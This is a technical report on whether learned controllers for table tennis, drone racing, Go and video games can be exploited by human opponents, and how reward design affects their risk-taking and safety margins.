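Ace also varies its serves to keep opponents from learning them during a match. It groups the serves by spin and picks the least-used serve from a different group each time. In March 2026, opponents failed to return 23 of its 109 serves, compared with 2 of 125 in February. The new selection method could explain the increase, but the opponents were different, so the comparison is weak.

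### How each side won its points

In the 2025 matches, people found that fast topspin worked against Ace and kept using it. SlashGear reports that they scored mostly with this shot, while Ace scored with several kinds. Nature Asia likewise attributes Ace's points more to varied spin than to speed.

Ace returned over 75 per cent of balls spinning at up to about 72 turns a second (450 radians per second), far better than earlier robots. But top-level shots can exceed 160 turns a second. In 2026 the professionals put much more spin on the ball than the 2025 opponents had, and Ace couldn't match their heaviest shots in rallies.

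A high return rate doesn't rule out a weakness. Takenaka, who has both beaten Ace and lost to it, noticed that Ace returned complex spin with complex spin, but returned a serve with little spin as a plain ball that was easy to attack. Takenaka said this was probably the key reason for winning. Those returns would have counted as successes because they landed on the table, but the return rate doesn't measure what happens on the next shot.

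Stronger opponents also exposed errors in the simulator. It overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, so a simulated smash dropped sooner than a real one. The error did little harm when opponents hit more slowly, and the team discovered it only as the smashes got harder. The reality gap and the opponent gap are therefore difficult to treat as separate problems, because an opponent's shots determine which of the simulator's errors matter.

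Guilherme Maeda, who works on Ace's serves and evaluation, says that every opponent teaches the team something or reveals a flaw. The matches were in effect part of the development process. This is sensible engineering, but it means a flaw one player found in December may be gone by the time another player looks for it in March.

### An opponent that is hard to read

People playing Ace had to adapt without some of the cues they usually get from an opponent. Mayuka Taira, who lost to Ace in December 2025, said that its lack of reactions made it impossible to sense which shots it disliked. Hirano said she can guess when a human opponent is discouraged or flustered and change her play accordingly, but she couldn't do this against Ace.

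Hirano observed that the direction of Ace's shots is also hard to predict from its movement, because the robot gets into position early, stops and then hits. The team had added a reward for moving to a good hitting position in advance, to give the robot more time against faster balls. This reward probably also made its shots harder to predict.

This could be a lasting advantage or just unfamiliarity, because Hirano was describing her first meeting with the robot. Takenaka's discovery depended only on comparing what went over the net with what came back, not on reading emotions. Dürr concedes that professionals are very good at adapting and finding weaknesses, and says his team is working on this. We would learn more about adaptation from ten matches against the same professional, with the robot left unchanged, than from ten more first meetings.

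Some kinds of player already seem to do better against Ace than others. Hirano guessed that Ace could be in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because a man with a stronger serve or more power might break through its defence. The 2026 results fit that guess. Ace won at least three quarters of its matches in every session against a woman, but against the four men it won 100, 50, 33 and 0 per cent. The one player it never beat, Ono, had a best ranking of only 296th. With only four men and four women, this pattern may be chance, but it is also what we would expect if an opponent's style matters as well as their standard.

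### Why a long rally isn't a match

Many table tennis robots have shown their ability in rallies rather than matches. In a friendly rally, the human partner tries to keep the ball in play and sends shots the robot can reach, which in the formula above means picking the $D$ that makes $R$ high. An opponent in a match picks the $D$ that makes $R$ low, so the same robot can look excellent in a rally and helpless in a match.

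The humanoid robot in *HITTER* (2025) can rally with a person and with a second robot running the same policy. A rally between the two robots is even less demanding than one with a friendly person, since each robot receives only the kinds of shot that its own policy produces. The robot can't serve, so a person has to start every rally. The team leaves skilled opponents to future work, in which the robot would learn an opponent's characteristics by watching and then adjust its strokes during play.

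*From Hitter to Player* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that plays games against people. One network controls its strokes, and another chooses which of nine areas of the table to aim for, taking the opponent's position into account. That position came from a simulated opponent in training and from motion capture of the human in the real games, during which the stroke network stayed frozen. This robot is closer than Ace to a controller that prepares for people by playing against programs.

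The robot beat one recreational player 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. If those scores are in the order of play, the human's share of the points rose from 27 to 35 to 45 per cent, as we would expect if the player was learning how the robot plays. But three different scores will fall in rising order one time in six by chance, and the games stopped before we could see whether the trend would continue.

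## Can people exploit weaknesses that artificial opponents never exposed?

A person who plays the same policy repeatedly may find a weakness that none of its training opponents exploited. Average results can easily hide such a weakness. Training optimizes the policy's average result over a mix of opponents, and most tests also report an average, but someone searching for weaknesses won't play like a random opponent from that mix. The relevant measure is then the policy's result against the opponent best suited to beat it.

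### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, let $v$ be the result that an equilibrium strategy guarantees. A policy's exploitability is how far it falls below that result against its worst possible opponent:

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = v - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, $v$ is zero. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time, and scissors a quarter of the time.

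| Opponent | Rounds won | Rounds lost | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Always paper | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Always scissors | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Random, all three equally | 33% | 33% | 0 |

This player's exploitability is 0.25 points a round. It breaks even against the random opponent and against an even mix of the other three, as an equilibrium player would. A test that averaged over those opponents would not detect that the player chooses rock too often.

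Always playing paper can beat a particular policy, even though it is a bad strategy in general because it loses every round to scissors. An opponent can therefore beat a policy without being good at the game. The opponent may take a while to notice that paper is working, because single rounds vary so much that the expected gain reaches twice its standard error only after about 44 rounds.

Any opponent's success against a policy gives a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. To find a strong opponent, researchers usually freeze the policy and train an attacker against it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that this turns the game into an ordinary Markov decision process, with the frozen policy as part of the environment. A person who races a frozen policy ten times has the same advantage of facing a fixed opponent.

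### Winning by lying down

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies for simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. In one game, a runner has to reach a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of the time. The attacker, a blocker trained for 20 million steps (less than 3 per cent of the runner's training), won 86 per cent of the time. It never stood up, and lay on the ground in a contorted position.

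To test whether the attacker was winning by physically getting in the way, the researchers hid its movements from the runner by fixing its reported position at a typical starting value. The runner then won 99 per cent of the time, which showed that the attacker had been winning through what the runner observed. When the researchers hid the normal blocker's position in the same way, the blocker's share of wins rose from 47 to 78 per cent.

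Blockers that moved at random or stayed still won less than 1 per cent of games, so strange behaviour alone rarely beat the runner. The contorted positions worked because training had selected them for their effect on this runner.

The attack was much weaker when the rules restricted how the attacker could use its body. In simulated sumo, a robot that falls over loses, so the attacker could not win by lying down and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of their games. Against two other victims, the attacker won only 62 and 45 per cent of its games, less often than an ordinary opponent did.

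### A blind spot in Go

These simulated robots weren't very skilled, so their weaknesses might have come from poor training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, the strongest public program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by self-play and also searches ahead during a game. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches for each move.

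The team's first attacker tricked a version of KataGo without search into ending games early, while KataGo was behind on points. The team added a rule that prevented this, and the attacker then lost every game. They trained a new attacker against the repaired program, using about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker places a few stones and lets KataGo surround them with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before it loses the ring, often only one move before.

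The attacker, which human amateurs can beat, won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. If both sides play black and white equally often, $v$ is half a win per game, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.47 wins out of a possible 0.5. More search helped KataGo only a little. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

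People can use the attacker's strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat anyone.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practised with it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this flaw before. The positions rarely occur in human games, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023). So people played KataGo for about three years without finding a weakness that a person could exploit once an attacking program had revealed it, which is a reason to doubt that practice alone would expose a racing drone's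 worst weaknesses.

Self-play probably missed this weakness for a related reason. A copy of KataGo that misjudges rings is unlikely to try to capture one, so neither side learns that the ring is in danger.

### What later defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. Soon afterwards, the original attacker won none of 50 games, but after further training it won 47 per cent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested a later version of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

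| Defence | Old attackers' wins | New or retrained attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | 0 of 50 games | 56% at 65,536 visits (May 2024 version) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| A different kind of neural network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Each defence held up fairly well against the attacks it was meant to stop. But the new attackers mostly found other versions of the same ring, with a different size or different stones inside. These differences hardly matter to a person. One attacker also found a new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

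The defences did increase the computing needed for attacks. After the nine rounds, a fresh attacker won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that discovering a new attack took 18 times as much computing as fixing a known one in their nine-round experiment. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

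Changing the network ruled out one explanation for the flaw, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play itself. They see promise in training against a varied population, which would include league training, but they didn't test any such method. The Zurich drones trained in a league, so their training isn't directly comparable to the training that failed in Go. The league also isn't evidence that the drones are safe from exploitation, because its pool contained no opponent trained to beat the finished policy.

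Pelrine's attempts to copy the newer attacks give a rough idea of how much practice a skilled person needs. One attack took more than 20 attempts against a KataGo version at 512 visits, while another worked on the third attempt, even at 4,096 visits. The two-stone trick succeeded only against a program with almost no search, because a person can't easily maintain the delicate balance it requires across the whole board.

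### When the public could play many times

In April 2019, OpenAI ran a large public test of OpenAI Five, its program for playing Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. The program had just beaten the world champions. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one program, and it invited the public to find out whether the same was true of the new one.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams over four days, counting games that people abandoned as wins for the program. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) adds that 29 teams shared the 42 human wins, and that one team won ten of them.

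That team won its ten games in a row, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, and used split-pushing throughout, a strategy that spreads players out to attack several parts of the map at once. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group fights, so split-pushing may have kept it from doing what it did best. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries.

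Those ten games barely affected the headline figure, lowering OpenAI Five's win rate from 99.6 per cent to 99.4. Most teams also had little opportunity to experiment, since they played an average of just over two games each. GamesBeat puts the average playing time at two and a half hours per person, although one person played for nearly 30.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the game's official server (Google DeepMind, 2019). Its opponents in this public trial didn't know they were playing a program (PC Gamer, *How a team of AI researchers took on all comers*), so they had no particular reason to look for a machine's weaknesses. The trial measured how AlphaStar did against people who played normally, and a program can rank highly against them and still be highly exploitable.

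Irpan (2019), in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, notes that AlphaStar still lost some games to professionals. He reports a rough consensus that it had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game but made up for them with very good execution. A drone's speed might similarly hide gaps in how it handles opponents.

### Recent work on moving bodies

Go moves are discrete, while a drone's thrust can take any value within a range. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that an earlier method for continuous control, which trained policies against past versions of their opponents, was not studied for exploitability. It also describes extending counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that has beaten professionals at poker, to complex games with continuous actions as an open challenge. *DiffFP* uses fictitious play, in which a learner trains against a mixture of its opponents' past strategies, and aims to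 make its policies harder to exploit.

A policy that survives an attack may simply have faced a weak attacker. In *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots' movements against a learned attacker, this is a known danger of zero-sum training. There, the attacker is rewarded only for the robot's losses, and it may stop improving. The robot then becomes good at resisting that attacker and little else. The proposed remedy gives the attacker a separate reward for making the robot fail in unsafe ways:

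$$\max_{\text{adv}}\ \left(V^{\text{adv}} - V^{m}\right)$$

where $V^{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's expected reward and $V^{m}$ the robot's. For racing, a similar attacker could earn reward for causing crashes as well as for winning.

Researchers can also find failures without training an attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for varied situations in which a policy does badly. It needs no training and works with any kind of policy. A racing team could search this way over a rival's positions and speeds near a gate. But many of the situations it found might never arise in a race, whereas a trained attacker that has to fly there from the start can only produce reachable ones.

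No opponent in the 64,000 simulated races of Geles and colleagues had trained specifically to beat the frozen league policy, so the races give only a weak lower bound on its exploitability.

### What carries over to a physical controller

A pilot can't do most of what the simulated attackers did. A drone has to stay in the air, and a pilot who wants to win has to keep passing gates, so the sumo result is a better guide here than the result with the blocker on the ground. Gleave and colleagues also found that policies with human-like bodies were far more vulnerable than policies with simpler four-legged ones. They link this to the number of values an attacker can influence. The Zurich policy receives six numbers for each rival, which leaves much less to manipulate than the joints of a simulated human.

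Swift received no information about its opponent, so, like the runner whose view of the attacker was blocked, it could not have been disturbed by a pilot flying oddly. But a pilot willing to risk damaged hardware could have gained by bumping into it, because Swift couldn't recover from a collision. The pilot would have needed to understand the rules and what Swift hadn't learned, but would not have needed to make any strange movements.

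The weaknesses people have found in physical machines so far are of this ordinary kind. Opponents of Google DeepMind's table tennis robot used backspin, one of Ace's opponents noticed that it answered plain serves with plain returns, and Minchan Kim waited for a drone to crash. They found these weaknesses within a few matches or races. Subtler ones, like the ring in Go, may take far more attempts to find, or may never be found.

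Suppose each attempt to exploit a weakness has a one-in-20 chance of working, which is roughly what Pelrine's hardest successful attack suggests. With one independent attempt per race, the chance of at least one success is 23 per cent in five races and 37 per cent in nine, and it takes 59 races to reach 95 per cent. A single success may not be enough, because a pilot who wins once after an unusual move can't easily tell whether the move was responsible.

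In the main contests, no pilot raced the same controller more than nine times. Schaepper raced the 2026 policy nine times, but only five of those races were duels, in which he could try out tactics against a single opponent. These are few races compared with the Dota trial, where people could play for hours and losing a game had no consequences.

Neither the drone races nor the published table tennis matches gave skilled people many sessions to search for weaknesses in an unchanged controller. The few players who faced Ace more than once came closest to this, but Sony kept working on the robot between their matches.

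Starting in a simulator could avoid much of the cost of such a test. Experienced drone pilots already fly in simulators, and crashes there damage nothing, so ten pilots could each race a frozen policy a hundred times and keep notes on what seemed to work. The team could also train an attacking policy and show the pilots its most successful races, since Pelrine learned the ring attack from that kind of record. The pilots would then try the best ideas in real flight. Some would fail because they depended on errors in the simulator, and others because a person with a 220-millisecond delay couldn't time them. A weakness that people are too slow to exploit might still matter in a race against another team's drone.

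## Do learned controllers keep safe margins when humans take more risk?

A person who falls behind in a race can endanger a machine by flying more recklessly, even without looking for a weakness in it. Geles and colleagues report that this happened in their races. Marvin Schaepper, the Swiss champion, was usually behind and tried increasingly aggressive manoeuvres to catch up, and he often hit a gate or lost control as a result. They write that the learned policies kept "consistent safety margins regardless of competitive standing", which they consider essential for machines that will share spaces with people.

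To keep a constant margin, a policy has to react to its opponent, giving way if the other pilot cuts across its path. Swift ignored its opponents, so being behind couldn't make it fly more riskily, but four of its ten losses came from collisions with them. We therefore need to know both whether policies take more risk when they are losing and whether they keep clear of a person who does.

### Did the pilot really take more risk?

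Schaepper completed all ten of his solo trials. His race completion fell to 53.33 per cent in the five duels and was 58.33 per cent in the four races against three machines. His gate count shows that at least three of the duels ended early. If he had been equally likely to fail in any of these 15 solo flights and duels, the chance of three failures all falling in the duels would have been about 2 per cent, so something about the duels almost certainly made him crash more.

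The best evidence that he was also trying harder comes from his first laps. His fastest took 6.627 seconds alone and 6.056 seconds in the duels, nearly 9 per cent less. Luck could explain some of this. He had ten first laps alone and at most five complete ones in the duels, so his fastest would have come in a duel up to one time in three even if nothing had changed. The size of the improvement makes luck less likely, but we can't say by how much without knowing how much his first laps normally varied. He may also have improved with practice, if he flew the duels after the solo trials.

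Despite the faster start, his best finishing time in the duels was 17.087 seconds, only 0.02 seconds better than his best alone. Either he set the fast first lap in a race he didn't finish, or he lost nearly all the gained time over the next two laps. Both explanations would be consistent with him pushing too hard.

The races against three machines fit this explanation less well. His best first lap in them was 6.554 seconds, hardly faster than when he flew alone, but he still failed to finish at least two of the four races. Crowding may have slowed him at the start, as it did the machines, and the drones' wakes or the difficulty of overtaking several of them at once may have caused some of his crashes.

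Schaepper's explanation, that falling behind early leads pilots to take riskier lines, supports the researchers' account. He knows the sport far better than anyone reading his lap times, but he was speaking about pilots in general, so his remark doesn't show which of his own crashes happened for that reason.

### The second he lost at the start

The single-lap times suggested that Schaepper was behind mainly because of the start. Geles and colleagues measured three-lap times from a flying start, with the drones already at speed as they passed the first gate, and these times support that explanation.

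| Best three laps | Policy | Pilot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing start | 16.065 s | 17.109 s | 1.04 s |
| Flying start | 15.62 s | 15.69 s | 0.07 s |
| Time added by the standing start | 0.45 s | 1.42 s | 0.97 s |

The last row is again only a rough subtraction, but it suggests that the pilot lost about a second more at the start than the machine did.

Geles and colleagues argue that because the two sides had similar flying-start times, neither was the better flyer, and any differences in the races must reflect competition. But the races began from a standing start, which left Schaepper about a second to make up on an opponent that was otherwise as fast as he was. To beat the machine's best duel time of 16.280 seconds, he would have had to fly almost 5 per cent faster than he ever did in his solo trials.

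The machine passed every gate in all five duels, so he couldn't count on it to make a mistake either. Taking more risk may therefore have been sensible for a pilot who wanted to win, and his crashes don't necessarily mean that he lost his composure.

The start also limits what we can learn about the machine from the races. With Schaepper behind it, the machine rarely had a human to chase. We would learn more from a race in which the machine is a few metres behind a pilot who is blocking the next gate or about to crash in front of it. Such situations were rare in the nine mixed races, except perhaps in the first moments after the signal.

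### Completion doesn't measure distance

The policy completed all five duels, but this doesn't show that it kept a constant safety margin. Its drone touched the pilot's in one duel, so the margin wasn't strictly constant, whoever caused the contact. One contact in five duels is compatible with a true contact rate of anywhere from 4 to 62 per cent (Wilson interval).

Geles and colleagues say they analysed the trajectories, but they publish no distances between drones, so readers can't compare the margins of a leading machine with those of a trailing one.

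The races without a human give some indirect evidence of how the policy flies when it is behind. In the three races between two drones and the three between three drones, nine drones finished behind another, and all nine passed every gate. If the policy flew recklessly whenever it was behind, we would expect some of them to crash. But nine finishes are too few to rule out a crash rate as high as 28 per cent, even if we treat them as independent. The drones in front were also flown by copies of the policy, so their behaviour was much more familiar to it than that of a human flying erratically.

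Anyone could measure the margins directly from the public recordings, but nobody appears to have published such an analysis yet. It would start from the distance between a drone $i$ and its nearest rival at each moment,

$$s_i(t) = \min_{j \ne i} \lVert p_i(t) - p_j(t) \rVert$$

where $p_i(t)$ is the drone's position. The average of this distance would say little, because most of it would come from times when the drones were far apart. It would be better to take the closest 5 per cent of moments and compare those in which the machine was leading with those in which it was trailing, on the same part of the track.

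The distance between two drones depends on how both of them fly. If a human pilot dives at a leading autonomous drone from behind, the distance shrinks even though the autonomous drone takes no extra risk. Clearance from the gates is easier to interpret because it depends mostly on the drone's own flying. If the policy flew closer to the gate frame when it was behind, it was taking more risk, even with no other drone nearby.

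The same measurement would help explain Schaepper's crashes. If he aimed closer to the gates than in his solo trials, he chose to take more risk. If he followed his usual lines but strayed from them more, pressure, distraction or disturbed air is a better explanation.

Kaufmann and colleagues have also published position recordings of Swift's races against three pilots, along with solo flights and analysis code. The recordings could show whether other champions changed their lines when they were behind, though they can't be used to test the 2026 policy. Swift would also be a useful comparison because it couldn't respond to a rival, so any margin it kept was due to the pilot or to luck.

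### What people in other sports do when they are behind

In weightlifting, the risk people choose can be measured separately from how well they perform, because athletes must announce a weight before trying to lift it. A heavier weight is worth more but harder to lift. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses 41,550 observations of 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships. Each athlete gets six attempts, and the ranking can change after every one.

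Athletes took the most risk when they were close behind the leaders. In sixth place, they announced 1.8 kilograms more than in first place, which is half the average increase from one attempt to the next. Below sixth place they became more cautious, and after 17th place their announcements no longer differed significantly from the leaders'. Genakos and Pagliero point out that an athlete far down the ranking has less chance of catching up, and so has less to gain from taking a risk.

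A pilot who is very far behind might become more cautious for the same reason. That could explain why Schaepper's best time against three machines was almost 9 seconds slower than his best time alone, although a mistake that lost him several seconds would look the same in the results.

The weightlifters who took more risk didn't perform worse at a given level of difficulty. An athlete was at least 10 per cent more likely to lift the announced weight when in sixth place than when in first. Genakos and Pagliero suspect that the leaders suffered from pressure. If drone pilots are similar, a trailing pilot crashes because the manoeuvres are difficult, not because of nerves.

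Bench-press competitions gave different results. Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, studied a public database with 175,983 lifters in its largest equipment category. Lifters attempted heavier weights under pressure from a rival, whether the rival was ranked above or below them. They were slightly more likely to succeed when defending their place, but less likely when trying to overtake someone, especially on the last attempt. So a competitor chasing a rival may choose a harder task and also perform it worse.

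These lifters were amateurs who competed without direct prize money, so people can take more risk under competitive pressure even when they aren't competing for money. Their responses varied. Men raised their weights more than women did, and experienced lifters responded more strongly to rivals above them. When Nishihata and Otani simulated competitions without pressure from rivals, many lifters chose lighter weights and still succeeded less often, while others did better. Because people respond so differently, one Swiss champion's behavior is weak evidence of how human pilots behave in general.

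People may also take more risk when they are ahead but under threat. *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) analyses crashes in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, from 1990 to 2003. Drivers crashed more often when rivals just below them in the ranking were close enough to take their place. This threat had a larger effect than rivals just above them, and its effect was strongest when the ranking changed little from race to race. Crashes alone can't show whether drivers were bolder or just drove worse, but the result suggests that a human pilot narrowly ahead of a machine could be as dangerous to it as one who is behind.

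The pilots who raced Swift slowed down when they had a clear lead. This is consistent with the NASCAR result, because a rival far behind poses little threat.

Not every study finds that those who are losing take more risk. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* reports that a natural experiment with professional teams didn't support the theoretical prediction that trailing teams would take more risk in the final stage because they had nothing to lose.

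None of these competitors faced a machine. Together, the studies suggest that the risk people take depends on how close their rivals are and how much they could gain or lose. Schaepper's races mostly covered one situation, in which a pilot trails an opponent that rarely makes a mistake.

### Why the Zurich policy had little reason to gamble

The policy's behaviour probably has a simpler explanation than Schaepper's. Its inputs don't include its rank, the laps left or the time. It can tell from a rival's position whether that rival is ahead, and its memory might let it keep track of the laps. But it has little reason to use this information, because its reward includes no bonus for winning or finishing. A pilot may take a big risk at the last gate because the race is about to end, but the policy gets no more reward for passing that gate than any other.

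The calculations below are this report's own, using the coefficients that Geles and colleagues published. At 20 metres per second, a drone earns 0.4 points per command for progress. Moving from last place to first of four earns it 0.0075 points, less than 2 per cent of that.

The discount also makes the policy short-sighted. With a discount of 0.985 per command, a reward that continues indefinitely is worth

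$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.985} \approx 67$$

times its value for a single command. Since 67 commands take 1.3 seconds, the policy effectively looks about 1.3 seconds ahead. A point that it will earn one lap from now is worth about 2 per cent of a point today. Seen from the start, a point at the finish is worth about six millionths.

Suppose the policy could gain something by making a risky move, with a probability $p$ of crashing at once. Let $V$ be the discounted reward it expects if it doesn't make the move and $G$ the extra reward if the move succeeds. A crash into a gate costs about one point as well as all future reward, so the move is worth making if

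$$(1-p)(V+G) - p > V, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{G}{V+G+1}.$$

At 20 metres per second, progress is worth about 26.7 points in total. Going from last to first in a four-drone race and staying there is worth 0.5 points. The policy should therefore accept a crash risk of no more than about 1.8 per cent to improve its rank. In a duel, where taking the lead is worth 0.33 points, the limit is about 1.2 per cent. These figures exclude the penalties for fast rotation and for flying close to a rival, which would usually make risky overtaking even less attractive.

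So it isn't surprising if the policy flew much the same way whether it was first or last. It does take risks, since a faster line earns more progress even if it passes closer to a gate, but the reward for those risks is about the same in any position. The same reasoning applies to an opponent-blind policy rewarded only for progress, so the Zurich policy's lack of recklessness when behind is weak evidence for league training, which matters more for avoiding rivals.

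Being behind matters to this reward only when a slower drone holds the policy up, because the policy then loses progress. Suppose it could fly at 20 metres per second but is stuck behind a pilot flying at 19. Getting past is worth 1.3 points in progress alone, and the policy should accept a crash risk of almost 5 per cent to do it, about four times the risk it should accept to take the lead in a duel.

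A policy stuck behind a slower human therefore has more to gain from taking a risk than one that is leading. The Zurich races hardly tested this situation because the policy was usually ahead of the pilot. The penalty for flying close to a rival discourages tight passes, but we don't know whether it is enough when a human is in front.

### What happens if only winning counts?

A different reward could make a machine behave much more like a desperate pilot. Suppose a machine is in second place near the end of a duel. If it stays on its steady line, it will finish, but it will win only if the leader crashes, which happens 10 per cent of the time. If it gambles on a faster line, it crashes half the time. When it survives, it overtakes the leader 60 per cent of the time, and it also wins if it fails to overtake but the leader crashes. The gamble therefore leads to a win 32 per cent of the time,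 second place 18 per cent and a crash 50 per cent.

These probabilities are invented, but they show how the best option depends on the reward.

| Reward | Steady line | Gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a win, otherwise nothing | 0.10 | 0.32 | Gamble |
| 2 for a win, 1 for second place | 1.10 | 0.82 | Steady line |
| 1 for a win, −0.5 for a crash | 0.10 | 0.07 | Steady line |
| The Zurich reward at 20 m/s | 27.0 | 13.1 | Steady line |

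A machine rewarded only for winning would take a 50 per cent risk of crashing here. If it were leading with a 90 per cent chance of winning, it would refuse the same risk, which would cut that chance to at most 50 per cent. Its safety margins would therefore depend on its place in the race. To make it refuse the risk here, the penalty for a crash would have to be at least 44 per cent of the reward for a win.

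The leader's reliability matters too. If the leader crashes with probability $q$, the steady line wins with probability $q$, while the gamble wins with probability

$$0.5\,\big(0.6 + 0.4q\big) = 0.3 + 0.2q.$$

The gamble is better as long as $q$ is below 37.5 per cent. Schaepper faced machines that finished every duel, so he had little to gain by waiting. Minchan Kim had good reason to wait, and he won the Abu Dhabi final when the machine crashed. Both pilots could have been choosing sensibly with the same aim of winning. Even if a machine never takes more risk itself, making it more reliable may therefore lead the pilots trailing it to do so.

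Pasumarti and colleagues trained drones with a reward that comes much closer to paying only for wins, although it still pays five points for each gate a drone passes in second place. That makes the gamble less attractive early in a lap, because a crash forfeits the remaining gates. Suppose the machine in the example is on its last lap with $k$ gates left and can take the lead only at the final one. A win is then worth 55 points more than second place, made up of the 50-point lap bonus and five extra points for the last gate. A crash costs two points. Leaving out the discount and the penalty for rotation, the expected rewards are

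$$\text{steady} = 5k + 5.5, \qquad \text{gamble} = 2.5k + 16.6.$$

The gamble is better than the steady line when four or fewer gates remain, and worse when there are more. A machine trained this way could look safe for most of a race and become dangerous just before the finish, and an average over the whole race would largely hide that change.

The drones that Pasumarti and colleagues trained adjust their flying to the competition. After a rival crashed, their average speed fell, and their top speed dropped from 9.9 to 8.7 metres per second. The difference was largest at the final gate, which they passed at 8.3 metres per second against an active rival and at 5.4 once the rival had crashed. Pasumarti and colleagues describe the slower flying as risk-averse, because a drone whose rival is out of the race can collect the remaining rewards without hurrying.

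In one real race, a drone that was narrowly ahead took a wide line into a gate and forced the drone behind it to the outside, where it hit the frame. The researchers interpret this as a blocking move learned through competition. The reward did not specify blocking, but blocking helps a drone win. A human pilot in the second drone's place would have had less room because the drone ahead was blocking.

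These results show that a learned policy's margins can change with the state of the race when the reward favours winning. They don't confirm the prediction that a trailing machine will take more risks, because the researchers compared an active rival with a crashed one, not leading with trailing. Their policy also sometimes crashed while ahead when racing the erratic rival.

Testing the prediction in simulation would take little effort. Researchers could start the same policy five metres ahead of a rival in some races and five metres behind in others, with one lap to go, and compare how close it flies to the gates. They could then repeat the test with the Zurich policy behind a slower, erratic rival, the case missing from Schaepper's races.

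## How can safe conduct be built into a controller that must also win?

A reward based mostly on winning can lead a controller to take risks near the finish. Engineers can penalize contact in the reward, leave referees to punish it, or add a second program that overrides the policy when a collision is imminent. Nearly all the evidence from contests against people concerns the first option.

### What a drone pays for flying close

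The proximity penalty that Geles and colleagues use is zero until a rival is within 20 centimetres. For a drone flying at 20 metres per second, which earns 0.4 points per command for progress, the published coefficients give these values:

| Distance to the rival | Penalty per command |
|---|---|
| Just under 20 cm | 0.001 |
| 15 cm | 0.04 |
| 12 cm | 0.30 |
| 11.6 cm | 0.40 |
| 10 cm (contact) | 1.20 |

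The penalty for flying close therefore exceeds the reward for progress only in the last 1.6 centimetres before contact. A drone that approaches a rival at 5 metres per second crosses the whole penalty zone in 20 milliseconds, the time between two commands. The penalty can discourage drones from flying side by side for long, but it starts too late to warn of a fast approach.

Most of the deterrent against collisions comes from the future progress a drone loses by crashing. Hitting another drone at 20 metres per second carries a direct penalty of 1.2 points, but the drone also loses an average of 24 points in future progress because the collision usually ends the flight.

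Geles and colleagues tested different values of the coefficient $\lambda_4$, which scales the speed-dependent part of the penalties. Higher values made the drones slower but improved race completion. They chose 0.01, which kept lap times competitive and gave a completion rate of over 89 per cent when four copies of the policy raced each other.

Even with $\lambda_4$ at zero, a drone would lose almost a full point per command just before contact, so this test doesn't show what happens without a proximity penalty. At 20 metres per second, the part that depends on speed adds only a fifth to the penalty at the chosen value of $\lambda_4$. The test also used copies of the policy as opponents, so the best setting against people could be different.

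Geles and colleagues penalised proximity and collisions in the reward, and adjusted one of those penalties to get the balance they wanted. They write that their policies learned safe behaviour through self-play "without explicit safety constraints", which is true if a constraint means a limit that the policy can't cross. A penalty only reduces the reward, so a policy will risk incurring it if the expected gain is large enough.

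### Neither timid nor aggressive

Sony AI faced a harder version of this problem in Gran Turismo, a PlayStation racing game with realistic physics, because its policy's driving had to satisfy human referees. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting policy, GT Sophy, which raced some of the world's best players in 2021. GT Sophy issues ten commands a second and receives the exact positions and speeds of nearby cars, including those behind it.

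When Sophy was rewarded only for progress, it learned to follow a fast enough car and collect reward safely rather than risk a collision by overtaking. The team added a reward for gaining ground on nearby opponents and an equal penalty for losing it. This encouraged Sophy to overtake, but also to try to force its way past when there wasn't enough room.

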